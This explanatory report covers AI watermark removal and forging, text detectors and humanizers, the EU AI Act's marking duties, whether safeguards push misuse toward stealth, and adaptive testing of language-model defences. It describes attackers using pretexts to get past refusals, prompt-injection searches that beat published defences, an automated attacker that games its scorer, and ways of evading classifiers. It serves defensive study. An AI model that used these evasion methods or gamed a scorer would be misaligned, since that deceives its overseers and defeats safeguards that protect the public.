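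### Images and sound

Image watermarks survive everyday sharing more reliably than deliberate attempts to remove them. In October 2025, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues reported in *SynthID-Image* that Google had used its invisible watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames. A version that Google offers to partners held up well against common edits. This is useful because almost any picture that spreads online gets compressed and resized, but someone who wants to remove the mark will try more than common edits.

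Entrants in "Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024, had to remove invisible watermarks from pictures while keeping the pictures intact. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) explains that the judges set the detector to flag only 0.1 per cent of unmarked images and counted how many altered images it still recognised. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes the fifth-placed entry of 65, which removed the mark from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. Entrants could check their results up to five times a day, much as spammers sent test messages to their own mailboxes. An attacker without access to a detector would have to guess when the mark had gone.

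UnMarker, a removal tool that researchers presented in 2025, needs no such feedback. Its developers described it as universal, but later work disputes this. *DeMark* (2026) reports that UnMarker noticeably reduces image quality and takes up to five minutes per image. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) put the time at over ten minutes and consider UnMarker ineffective against marks built into the random noise from which a generator starts each picture. Both teams propose rival methods, so they have a reason to stress UnMarker's weaknesses.

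Removing a watermark may not require a specialist tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared UnMarker with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on one kind of watermark. GPT-4o removed the watermark more effectively than the basic version of UnMarker. Another version of UnMarker left the watermark detectable in 18 per cent of images, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-4o.

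Cao and colleagues tested their own method on nine watermarks that each hide a string of bits in an image. Afterwards, the detectors read 53 per cent of the bits correctly on average, when guessing would give 50 per cent. A faster version takes half a second per image, so one computer could process 10,000 images in under an hour and a half. A tool that takes five minutes per image would need about five weeks.

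Both versions also removed Google's SynthID-Image mark from every picture in a test. This doesn't contradict Google's results, which concerned common edits.

Defenders have also responded. Cao and colleagues built a detector for pictures altered by their own method, which could be useful because few honest people would have a reason to alter pictures that way. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (November 2026) proposes a watermark designed to resist UnMarker. Cao and colleagues had published their faster attack three months earlier.

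Results for audio are more mixed. *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?* (2026) tested ten audio watermarks and removed the fragile ones with little loss of sound quality. Watermarks placed in the compressed representation that an audio model works with survived, but the attacks were simple and involved no training. *KeyBound* (2026), which presents its own audio watermark, describes removal by an attacker who can train against the detector as an unsolved problem for this kind of watermark.

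Developers of audio watermarks also have to trade robustness against sound quality. A watermark is hardest to hear where louder sounds cover it, but compression and noise removal discard those parts of the audio. In KeyBound's tests, as the watermark became harder to hear, the share of its bits that survived noise removal fell from 99.8 to 79.2 per cent.

### Lost metadata and forged marks

Soon after video generators began putting visible logos on their clips, services that erase the logos appeared. Like the websites that package jailbreaks, these services let people with no technical skill use a method someone else worked out.

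Many companies also attach provenance metadata, a digitally signed note in a file that records where the file came from. The main standard is C2PA, which camera manufacturers also use. Nobody can alter the note undetected without the signing key, but anyone can delete it, and people often do so by accident. A screenshot doesn't copy the note, and converting or re-saving a file can remove it. Some platforms strip metadata from everything users upload, so a picture can lose its note before the public sees it.

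The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) addresses only part of this problem. AI companies that sign it agree to make their best efforts to preserve metadata in the files their systems process. If they also run a social network or search engine, the Code only encourages them to preserve it there.

A watermark in the picture or sound itself is harder to lose, but someone may be able to copy it onto genuine material. A politician caught on tape could then point to the AI mark as proof that the recording is fake. *KeyBound* reports a test in which researchers moved marks from one recording to another. The detector accepted every moved mark when nothing tied the mark to its original recording, but only 4 per cent of them when the mark depended on the recording's content.

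Genuine material can also acquire a mark without forgery. If a journalist has Claude translate an article, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so it carries a watermark just as an article Claude invented would. Anthropic says its mark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point. A platform that deleted everything with an AI mark would therefore delete some honest work, and attackers could get real footage taken down by forging a mark on it.

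### Detectors and humanizers

AI-text detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero look for patterns common in AI prose. Anthropic's examples include overuse of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and of the word "quietly". These detectors don't need a watermark key or an AI company's cooperation, so they can be used on text from open-weight models that add no watermark.

Detectors' error rates are harder to guarantee than those of watermarks, because a detector's false-positive rate depends on the writer. A watermark's key is random, so a company can calculate how often human text will match it by chance, whoever wrote it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that several detectors were biased against non-native English speakers. They also cite OpenAI, which told teachers that year that AI detectors do not work. Detectors have changed since, but a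 person's natural style may still resemble a machine's.

The statistical difference between AI and human writing also limits how well any detector can work. The share of AI texts it catches minus the share of human texts it wrongly flags cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two kinds of writing, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.6 and a school accepts a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, no detector can catch more than 61 per cent of AI texts. Longer texts usually increase the distance because they contain more evidence.

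People who want to get past detectors can buy "humanizers", which reword AI text to try to make it more like human writing. A detector company can respond by buying a humanizer, running thousands of AI texts through it and retraining its detector on the results. The humanizer's seller can then try new wordings against the retrained detector until they pass, and the detector company has to retrain again.

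Retraining detectors works best while humanizers leave traces, such as odd synonyms. As humanizers improve, their output looks more like human writing, and a detector trained to flag it is more likely to flag human writing too. In June 2026, the European Commission's Code described methods for detecting AI content without relying on a mark as not yet mature enough to meet the law's standards. It left them optional and allowed companies to restrict the results to verified experts.

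Humanizers, tools that reword AI text to evade detection, can make accusations less reliable even if the detector's false-positive rate stays the same. Suppose a university receives 50,000 essays a year, 10,000 of them written by AI, and its detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 40,000, or 400 essays. If the detector catches 80 per cent of the AI essays, it flags 8,000 of them, so about one accusation in 21 is false. If humanizers cut the catch rate to 20 per cent, it flags only 2,000 AI essays, and one accusation in six is false.

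A wrongly accused student has little to offer in defence beyond drafts and notes, because the detector's score is based on the text's style, not on evidence of how it was written. Some honest students may run their own work through a humanizer to avoid a false accusation. A detector trained to recognise humanized text would then be more likely to flag their work.

Detectors are more useful for measuring how much AI text there is than for judging individuals. If a detector flags a share *p* of texts, catches a share *c* of AI texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true share of AI text is

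(*p* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

The study of AI-written spam used emails from before ChatGPT to check how often its detector wrongly flagged human writing. Humanizers reduce the share of AI-written texts that a detector catches, so researchers have to keep measuring that as well. Suppose half of all texts are AI-written and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human-written ones. If the share of AI-written texts it catches has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent but the researchers still use 80, they will estimate that only 37 per cent of all texts are AI-written.

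### What a removable mark can still do

Many people who make pictures or text with AI have no reason to hide it, so they won't pay for a removal tool or spend time on one. A watermark that can be removed still labels what they make, as long as it survives ordinary sharing.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 pictures are photographs and the other 500 come from AI systems that watermark their output. If people remove the watermark from 50 of the AI pictures, a viewer with a detector can still identify the other 450. Only 9 per cent of the 550 unmarked pictures are then from AI, compared with 50 per cent of the whole collection. The watermark has helped, but it could also make viewers too confident in unmarked pictures, because the remaining fakes come from people who deliberately hid their origin.

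The number of people who leave marks in place may also change. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) relays a remark by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. If platforms display the marks prominently, even advertisers who don't intend to deceive anyone will have a commercial reason to remove them.

### Marking duties in the European Union

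Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark their systems' audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". This qualification means that no company has to produce a mark that nobody can remove, so the impossibility theorem doesn't make the law unworkable.

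The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gave older systems until 2 December, a grace period that has ended. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

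The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate.

For images, audio and video, signatories generally have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. In the worked example above, a 200-token passage was easy to detect before rewording but not after. According to the Code, marks in shorter texts may be less reliable.

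The code of conduct on AI-generated content calls for marks that withstand deliberate attack. The law firm PLMJ's summary, *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), lists screenshots, resizing, translation and attempts at removal among the conditions that a company's marks and detectors must handle.

A watermark is of little use if nobody can detect it, but a detector that anyone can use also lets attackers check whether they have removed the watermark. For pictures, sound and video that the public may see, the Code requires public access to a detector, normally free. For plain text, companies may limit access to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Anthropic limits access in this way for Claude's text watermark, so ordinary readers can't check an article for it.

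Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector in turn, as CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) points out. Signatories to the Code have until 2 February 2027 to provide a common way of finding the right detector. A draft of the Code would have required a watermark that anyone could read in images, audio and video, but according to the law firm Freshfields, the final version makes this only one of several options.

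Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools whose purpose is to defeat the marks, but the people who run removal services have no reason to sign. Humanizers may fall under the law anyway. According to the law firm William Fry's summary, the Commission's guidelines exempt grammar correction but not paraphrasing that changes a text's meaning, style or structure. A humanizer sold in Europe would then have to mark its own output, which would defeat much of its purpose. Sellers therefore have a strong incentive to ignore the rule or operate from elsewhere.

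Open-weight models are another gap in watermarking, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can usually leave out a watermark that the software adds as the model generates text.

The EU's AI Office plans to review the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* at least every two years, according to the European Commission's Q&A page on the Code. Attacks meant to work on any image watermark went from taking minutes per picture to half a second in the year or so between UnMarker and the method of Cao and colleagues.

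## Do safeguards leave behind misuse that is harder to detect?

Refusals, classifiers and account bans, like watermarks, tend to miss the people who try hardest to hide, so they almost certainly raise the share of the remaining misuse that is hard to detect. It is much less clear whether they raise the total amount of hard-to-detect misuse, and no published data on AI misuse seem to settle the question.

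The remaining misuse can become harder to detect by three routes, which can operate at the same time:

- **Filtering:** the safeguard removes crude attempts and leaves careful ones, although nobody has changed what they do.
- **Learning:** people whom the safeguard has blocked switch to methods that are harder to detect.
- **Departure:** they take their misuse to a system that nobody monitors.

Filtering is selection, while learning and departure are kinds of adaptation. A developer's records can look much the same in all three cases, but the right response differs. The developer needs to retrain its classifier on people's new methods if they are learning, but even a perfect classifier won't catch people who have left.

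### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 people each try to misuse a chatbot once, and that the developer catches most of the crude attempts but few of the stealthy ones (all the numbers are invented):

| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Caught | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 600 | 570 (95%) | 30 |
| Moderate | 300 | 180 (60%) | 120 |
| Stealthy | 100 | 10 (10%) | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 240 |

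Stealthy attempts made up 10 per cent of all attempts but 37.5 per cent of the successful ones. This difference comes entirely from filtering. Nobody has adapted, and slightly fewer stealthy attempts succeeded than would have without the safeguard.

In a second round, the 240 people who succeeded try again in the same way. Of the 760 who were caught, 10 per cent (76) switch to stealthy methods, 30 per cent (228) move to an unmonitored model, and 60 per cent (456) quit. The developer catches about 117 of the 316 attempts on its own model and misses about 199. Adding the 228 people on the unmonitored model brings the number who succeed to about 427.

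Successful misuse has risen by 78 per cent since the first round, although it is still less than half of the 1,000 cases that would succeed without any safeguard. The developer might wrongly conclude that it has nearly solved the problem, because it sees detections fall by 85 per cent.

The fall in detections hardly depends on what the blocked people do, so a developer can't tell by counting detections whether they quit or moved to the unmonitored model. If all 760 had quit, the developer would have caught about 110 attempts in the second round, and about 130 would have succeeded. If all 760 had moved, the developer would still have caught about 110, but about 890 would have succeeded.

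Successful misuse rises mainly because some blocked people move to the unmonitored model. With the other rates unchanged, it would have fallen if fewer than about 5 per cent of them had moved. The total stays below 1,000 regardless of how many blocked people turn to stealth, move or quit, but only because no new people arrive.

The conclusion can change depending on how much harm each success does. Suppose a stealthy success does ten times as much harm as any other. Without a safeguard, each round would cause 1,900 units of harm. With the safeguard, the second round causes about 1,770, a reduction of only 7 per cent. If a stealthy success did more than about 13 times as much harm, the safeguard would increase harm.

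That calculation assumes a beginner who learns to hide does as much damage as an expert. If the extra harm comes from the expert's skill rather than from hiding, the second round causes about 1,200 units, and the safeguard still prevents more than a third of the harm.

### Riskier accounts at Anthropic

Crude requests are generally easier to catch than careful ones, so any safeguard that works at all should filter out more of the crude ones. The size of this effect is harder to establish. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's investigators examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the threat the attacker posed, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from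 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work. They have some direct evidence, because help with developing malware and other tools became less common, while help with exploring a network after a break-in became more common. But filtering out low-risk accounts could produce the same rise in average risk. The share of higher-risk accounts would rise by as much as it did if their number stayed the same and the number of low-risk accounts fell by about 60 per cent. Better detection may also have contributed, as the investigators acknowledge, and Claude became more capable during the year.

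A high risk score also doesn't mean that an account was hard to detect. About 84 per cent of the accounts used Claude to help evade defences on the computers under attack, such as antivirus software, which is different from evading Anthropic's own detection. Anthropic had caught all 832 accounts, so they can't show how much misuse was stealthy enough to escape detection.

### Do blocked people learn?

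Google has described clear cases of attackers adapting to refusals. An attacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into, and Gemini declined. When the attacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, Gemini gave useful help. Google says the attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks. An Iranian state group tried similar pretexts after refusals, such as claiming to be working on a final university project.

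These attackers learned to get past refusals but not to avoid detection. Repeating the same story across prompts gives the developer a pattern to look for, and Google found both groups. The Iranian group also gave Gemini a script containing an encryption key and the address of its control server, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says this helped the company disrupt the campaign. Google's reports would not include attackers who also learned to avoid detection.

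A few cases can't show how common learning is. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) is the best large study of what people do after a safeguard stops them. It uses 412 million Facebook comments that American adults posted in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook generally hid comments that scored above one threshold, and deleted those above a higher one and warned the people who posted them. Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold are nearly alike, so any difference in what the people who posted them do next is probably due to the deletion.

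Among people with no recent violations, those just below the threshold had an average of a further 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Having a comment deleted cut this average by 0.12, or about half, and cut the number of comments people posted by 4.6, from about 13. After four weeks the effect on posting had faded, but Facebook was still hiding or deleting fewer of their comments.

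Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, conclude that moderation makes people follow the rules. But they measured rule-breaking by counting Facebook's own interventions. In their data, a person who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would look the same as one who stopped making threats.

Another result suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. In short threads, deleting a comment also reduced rule-breaking among the other participants. Facebook didn't tell them about the deletion, so they had little reason to start disguising what they wrote. The result doesn't show whether the people who were warned had reformed.

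### Coded vocabulary

Some social media users learn to hide their meaning by misspelling banned words, replacing them with emoji or agreeing on harmless substitutes, a practice known as algospeak. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how users who post videos promoting eating disorders respell terms after a platform bans them. These users also communicate through images and sounds, which a text filter can't read.

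Coded vocabulary is stronger evidence than a fall in detections that people are learning to evade detection, because deliberately misspelling a banned word has few other purposes. But a community's language and imagery also change with fashion, so a classifier trained on last year's videos may miss this year's even if nobody is trying to evade it.

Disguising a message to avoid detection can also make it harder for the intended audience to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways, each to five degrees, which produced 700 messages. They then asked language models to judge whether each message was misinformation and, in a separate test, to recover the original words.

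In this test, the disguises that best evaded detection also lost the most meaning. Getting half of the statements past GPT-4o-mini took an average of 2.7 code words, but after only one, the model recovered the original word just 40 per cent of the time. Misspellings mostly stayed readable, but the model still caught more than 80 per cent of the misspelled statements at the highest level of disguise.

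The readers were models rather than people, and Fillies and colleagues expect groups with more shared background to understand heavier disguises. The trade-off may also be weaker in chatbot misuse, because a disguised request has to make sense only to the chatbot, while a social media post has to make sense to many strangers. If a developer uses a smaller model to screen requests, an attacker may find wording that the chatbot understands and the smaller model doesn't.

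### Hiding instead of leaving

The spread of uncensored models shows that blocked people have an alternative, but not how many have switched to it. Some attackers clearly prefer to keep using monitored models. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who register accounts automatically, switch between them, and use intermediary services to get anonymous access to premium models. They would have little reason to do this if an unmonitored model served them just as well. These tactics make them harder to identify, even if their requests are as crude as before.

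Attackers can also move only part of an operation to another company's model. When attackers use several companies' models, OpenAI's investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). A developer might see as many malicious accounts as before while the most incriminating part of each operation happens on another company's model.

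### Why many misusers stay crude

Crude methods have persisted despite safeguards, which suggests that safeguards don't steadily drive misusers towards stealth. Most of the hackers in the Talos logs simply claimed to have permission, and some old spam techniques survived for years after filters could detect them.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) also found little sign of escalation in ordinary chatbot use. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, they compared jailbreaks with normal conversations in a set of 2.2 million, using measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability. The differences were negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons. In WildChat, their only dataset that covered a long enough period to show trends, users' messages grew no more complex over time, while the chatbot's answers became less toxic after June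 2023. The researchers argue that these findings challenge the idea of an escalating arms race.

Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak limits this result as evidence about stealth. They counted a jailbreak as successful if an automated score rated both the user's messages and the chatbot's answers as toxic, so a polite request for malware from someone who claims to be a student would probably count as a normal conversation. Complexity is also a poor measure of stealth, since a short, plausible lie can work better than an elaborate prompt. The study still suggests that many people who try to get toxic answers don't become more sophisticated.

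Malware provides a longer record. Security analysts run suspicious programs in a controlled environment to see what they do, so some malware checks for such an environment and does nothing harmful if it finds one. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) looked for 53 of these evasion techniques in more than 180,000 samples. About 30 per cent of the malware from 2016 used at least one, compared with more than 40 per cent in 2020. *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller rise, of 12 per cent over ten years, although the techniques changed considerably.

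Evasion became more common, but more than half of the 2020 samples still used none of the techniques that Maffia and colleagues could recognise. Some of these samples may have used undocumented techniques.

Hiding can also make attackers miss potential victims. Analysts often study malware in virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, so some malware stays inactive when it detects one. This became less common, probably because companies had moved many of their servers to virtual machines, and malware that avoided them would have missed real targets. Hiding the misuse of a chatbot has drawbacks too, since disguising or splitting up a request takes time, and a jailbroken model may give less accurate answers.

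AI may be making it easier for attackers to avoid detection. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until they no longer did. New detections used to slow such groups down, but Anthropic warns that capable attackers may now be able to evade them faster than defenders can deploy them. The group was hiding from its victims' security software, not from Anthropic. But if attackers can automate the disguising of chatbot requests just as easily, fewer of them will have a reason to keep making requests that are easy to detect.

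### The comparison with antibiotic resistance

In a summary of research on attacks against machine learning, Li writes that each deployed model "creates the selection pressure for its own circumvention". The phrase suggests a comparison with antibiotic resistance. A classifier blocks crude requests and lets stealthy ones through, much as an antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones alive.

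The resistant bacteria then multiply and take over the space that the others occupied. Stealthy scammers don't multiply when a developer blocks the crude ones. Their number grows only if other people learn to be stealthy or new stealthy scammers arrive. In the worked example, filtering alone reduced stealthy successes from 100 to 90.

The comparison with bacterial resistance fits methods of misuse better than it fits the people who use them. People can share or sell jailbreaks, much as bacteria can pass resistance genes to one another. The comparison also fits where misusers compete. For example, a large booter, a service that sells denial-of-service attacks, gained market share after the FBI closed its rivals. Sellers of jailbroken chatbots who are good at hiding may likewise pick up the customers of those who get caught.

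Resistance in bacteria arises by chance, whereas an attacker can study a classifier and design a way round it. Attackers, unlike bacteria, can also give up or go elsewhere. And a developer can retrain a classifier on a new jailbreak within days, while a new antibiotic takes years to develop.

Doctors use antibiotics sparingly so that they stay effective, but these differences give developers less reason to hold back on blocking crude requests. Letting those requests through would allow a great deal of misuse and gain little, because crude misusers do nothing to hold back the stealthy ones. Developers have a better case for using some detectors only to choose accounts to investigate, so that attackers learn less from them.

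### Telling the routes apart

Each route leaves different traces:

| Route | Stealthy attempts on the monitored model | Blocked users | Misuse on unmonitored systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Larger share, but no more of them | Don't change their methods | No increase |
| Learning | More of them | Return with disguised requests | No increase |
| Departure | Larger share, but no more of them | Disappear | Increases |

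To look for these traces, a developer needs a way to find misuse that its main classifier misses. Banks, scam victims and companies that investigate break-ins discover misuse without that classifier. If they reported a fixed share of successful misuse in the worked example, their reports would rise by 78 per cent while the developer's detections fell by 85 per cent. The developer could also check what proportion of the reported accounts had already triggered its classifier. A falling proportion would suggest that people were learning.

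Outside reports often can't show which AI model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. This makes it hard to tell whether attackers have learned to evade a model's safeguards or have stopped using that model.

#### Estimating the unseen cases

Two independent sources can also give a rough estimate of how much misuse both have missed. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count wild animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later catch a second sample. If a tenth of the second sample has tags, the first sample probably contained about a tenth of the whole population. With *n*₁ animals in the first sample, *n*₂ in the second and *n*₁₂ in both, *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the relation *n*₁/*N* ≈ *n*₁₂/*n*₂, so the total population is

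*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *n*₁₂

Researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate the extent of modern slavery and illicit drug use, according to *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025).

Suppose a developer's classifier finds 200 scam accounts, outside reports identify 90, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 90 / 30 = 600. Together, the lists contain 260 different accounts, so about 340 remain undetected.

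The formula assumes that the two lists are independent. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) warns that this assumption is often doubtful. If the developer had passed some of its findings to banks, for example, the overlap might be 60 instead of 30, and the estimate would fall from 600 to 300.

The formula also assumes that every account is equally likely to be on a given list, which is a serious problem when some accounts are stealthier than others. Suppose there are 1,000 crude accounts and 1,000 stealthy ones. The classifier finds 80 per cent of the crude accounts and 10 per cent of the stealthy ones, while outside reports find 40 and 5 per cent. The lists contain 900 and 450 accounts, with 325 on both, so the formula gives a total of about 1,250 instead of 2,000. By that estimate about 220 accounts remain undetected, but the true number is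 975, most of them stealthy.

Nothing in the result would reveal the mistake. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) found the same kind of silent failure when using capture-recapture to count actions missing from AI agents' logs. The simple formula also requires a fixed population, but banned users open new accounts and others leave. If stealthy accounts tend to be missing from both lists, the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum.

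#### Rollouts and stored traffic

A staggered rollout would give better evidence of learning. The developer could introduce a new classifier for a random half of its accounts and extend it to the rest a month later. If safeguards only filter, misusers in both halves should make about the same number of stealthy attempts. At the rates in the worked example, with 1,000 misusers in each half at the start, those facing the classifier would make 166 stealthy attempts in the second round, compared with 100 in the other half.

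The developer would need a separate detector to count the stealthy attempts, since the new classifier misses most of them. Attackers could also spoil the comparison by sharing what they learn or by moving to accounts in the unprotected half. A delay also leaves some misuse unblocked, which is hard to justify when the danger is a biological weapon. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold method avoids a deliberate delay because it uses differences in treatment that already exist. An AI developer could compare users whose requests scored just above and just below the blocking threshold, and check their later requests with a different classifier.

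Developers could also run a newer classifier over stored traffic. Suppose the old classifier caught 400 cases in January and 200 in June. If a newer one finds 500 in January's traffic and 480 in June's, misuse on the model has barely fallen, and people have learned to evade the old classifier. If it finds 500 and 240, the drop is mostly due to people stopping or leaving. A classifier trained only on recent attacks might miss methods that were common in January, which would make misuse appear to have grown.

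Spam researchers could use public archives to compare spam from different periods. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which is too short to compare January's traffic with June's. Keeping the traffic longer would reduce the privacy of honest users.

No AI developer seems to have published results from a staggered rollout or a retrospective scan of this kind, or an estimate of how much misuse it fails to detect. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on how well safeguards work in practice is lacking partly because developers release new models so quickly that there is little time to collect systematic data.

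Even if developers published all of this, departure to unmonitored models would still be the hardest route to measure, because people who run a model on their own computers send no traffic that a developer could scan. Researchers could ask offenders why they chose an unmonitored model, or check computers that police have seized for signs that the owner first tried a hosted one. Both methods would mostly reach people who had been caught.

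## How can an evaluation allow for attackers who adapt?

A developer deciding whether to release a safeguard needs to know how well it works against people who have had time to study it. Many published tests instead use a fixed set of old attacks. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but the attacks don't change when the safeguard blocks them.

### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

Researchers first encountered this problem in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a model mislabel it. They published many defences, but other researchers kept breaking them with variants of simple attacks that were already well known. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner documented this in 2018, warning of a "false sense of security" in their paper's title, and Tramèr and colleagues documented it again in 2020.

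Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same weakness in tests of defences for language models. They attacked twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

Two of the twelve defences dealt with jailbreaks. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection, which here means planting instructions in an email or web page so that someone else's AI agent will follow them.

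The team used four kinds of attacker. The first used the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to a prompt would help the attack. The second was a language model that learned from rewards for successful attacks. The third was an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising prompts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who joined the team's online competition.

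The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of prompt-injection tasks. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the test. The adaptive attack is the automated search, limited to 800 queries per task.

| Added defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
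| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

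MELON and PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, yet the search usually beat both. PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as with no defence, so some of its apparent robustness may come from blocking too much.

A model with no added defence can get a perfect score on a fixed test. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, perhaps because its training had covered similar attacks, but the search succeeded on 75 per cent of the same tasks.

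As a group, people did even better than the search. The competition offered prizes of up to $8,000 and didn't tell participants which defences they might face. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The best individual succeeded in 75 per cent, and the two others who tried all 29 did worse than the search. The group comparison favours people because many of them could try each scenario, while the search ran only once.

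These figures don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and let the search use classifiers' confidence scores, which outsiders usually can't see. They wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, and deliberately set aside how hard it would be. That is a fair test of a claim that a defence is secure. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know which attackers the defence would hold against and for how long.

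### What a better test contains

A better test starts with a description of the attacker the safeguard has to stop, including the money, time, queries and spare accounts they can use and how much they know about the safeguard. A classifier might stop a teenager with a free account and one evening, but fail against a reseller with $5,000 and several months.

Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows about the defence. MELON relies partly on a hidden prompt that the attacker isn't supposed to know. With the open-weight model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about the defence, and 95 per cent with the paper and the code. Secrecy helped, but secrets tend to leak, so a developer who tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence would have overestimated its protection.

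The testers then need time to adapt their attacks to the safeguard. Both people and software should take part, since each finds things the other misses. Someone also has to check the successes by hand. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attacker sometimes learned to exploit the scoring system, for example by repeating a phrase so often that the target model echoed it. This earned a high score without showing that the defence had meaningfully failed.

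An evaluation should test a safeguard on families of attack that were left out of its training. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on requests disguised in one simple code and tests it on requests in another. A good result shows that the classifier has learned about codes, but tells the developer little about how it handles requests split into harmless-looking steps. To learn how the classifier handles a method it has never seen, the developer would have to leave every split request out of training and then test on them.

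A developer can also split attacks by date, training on those known before a certain day and testing on later ones. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a safeguard for AI agents, which works through 1,024 tasks in a fixed order and can learn only from those it has already finished. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 14 per cent of tasks, compared with 24 per cent for the best rival system. The attacks came from existing collections and never responded to the safeguard, so the experiment shows how well a safeguard can learn when attackers do not adapt.

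#### Curves instead of single numbers

Results are most useful as a curve that shows how often attackers succeed at each level of effort. Suppose attackers beat one safeguard 5 per cent of the time within ten queries and 80 per cent within a thousand, while the figures for another are 20 and 30 per cent. If evaluators stopped at ten queries, they would see that the first safeguard is better against casual users but miss that the second is better against persistent ones.

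Guessing how such a curve continues is risky. When GPT-5 Mini used Spotlighting, the search succeeded on 47 per cent of tasks, and half of those successes came within about 74 queries. If every further query had been equally likely to work, the search would have succeeded on about 95 per cent of tasks by the 800th query. The actual curve flattened, and Nasr and colleagues report that the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

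A flat curve is weak evidence of security, though, because it may only mean that one method of attack has reached its limit. People, for example, succeeded where the search had failed. Developers should therefore draw a separate curve for each kind of attacker and focus mostly on the highest.

Evaluators also need to measure false positives alongside the curve, since two safeguards are comparable only if they block about the same share of legitimate requests.

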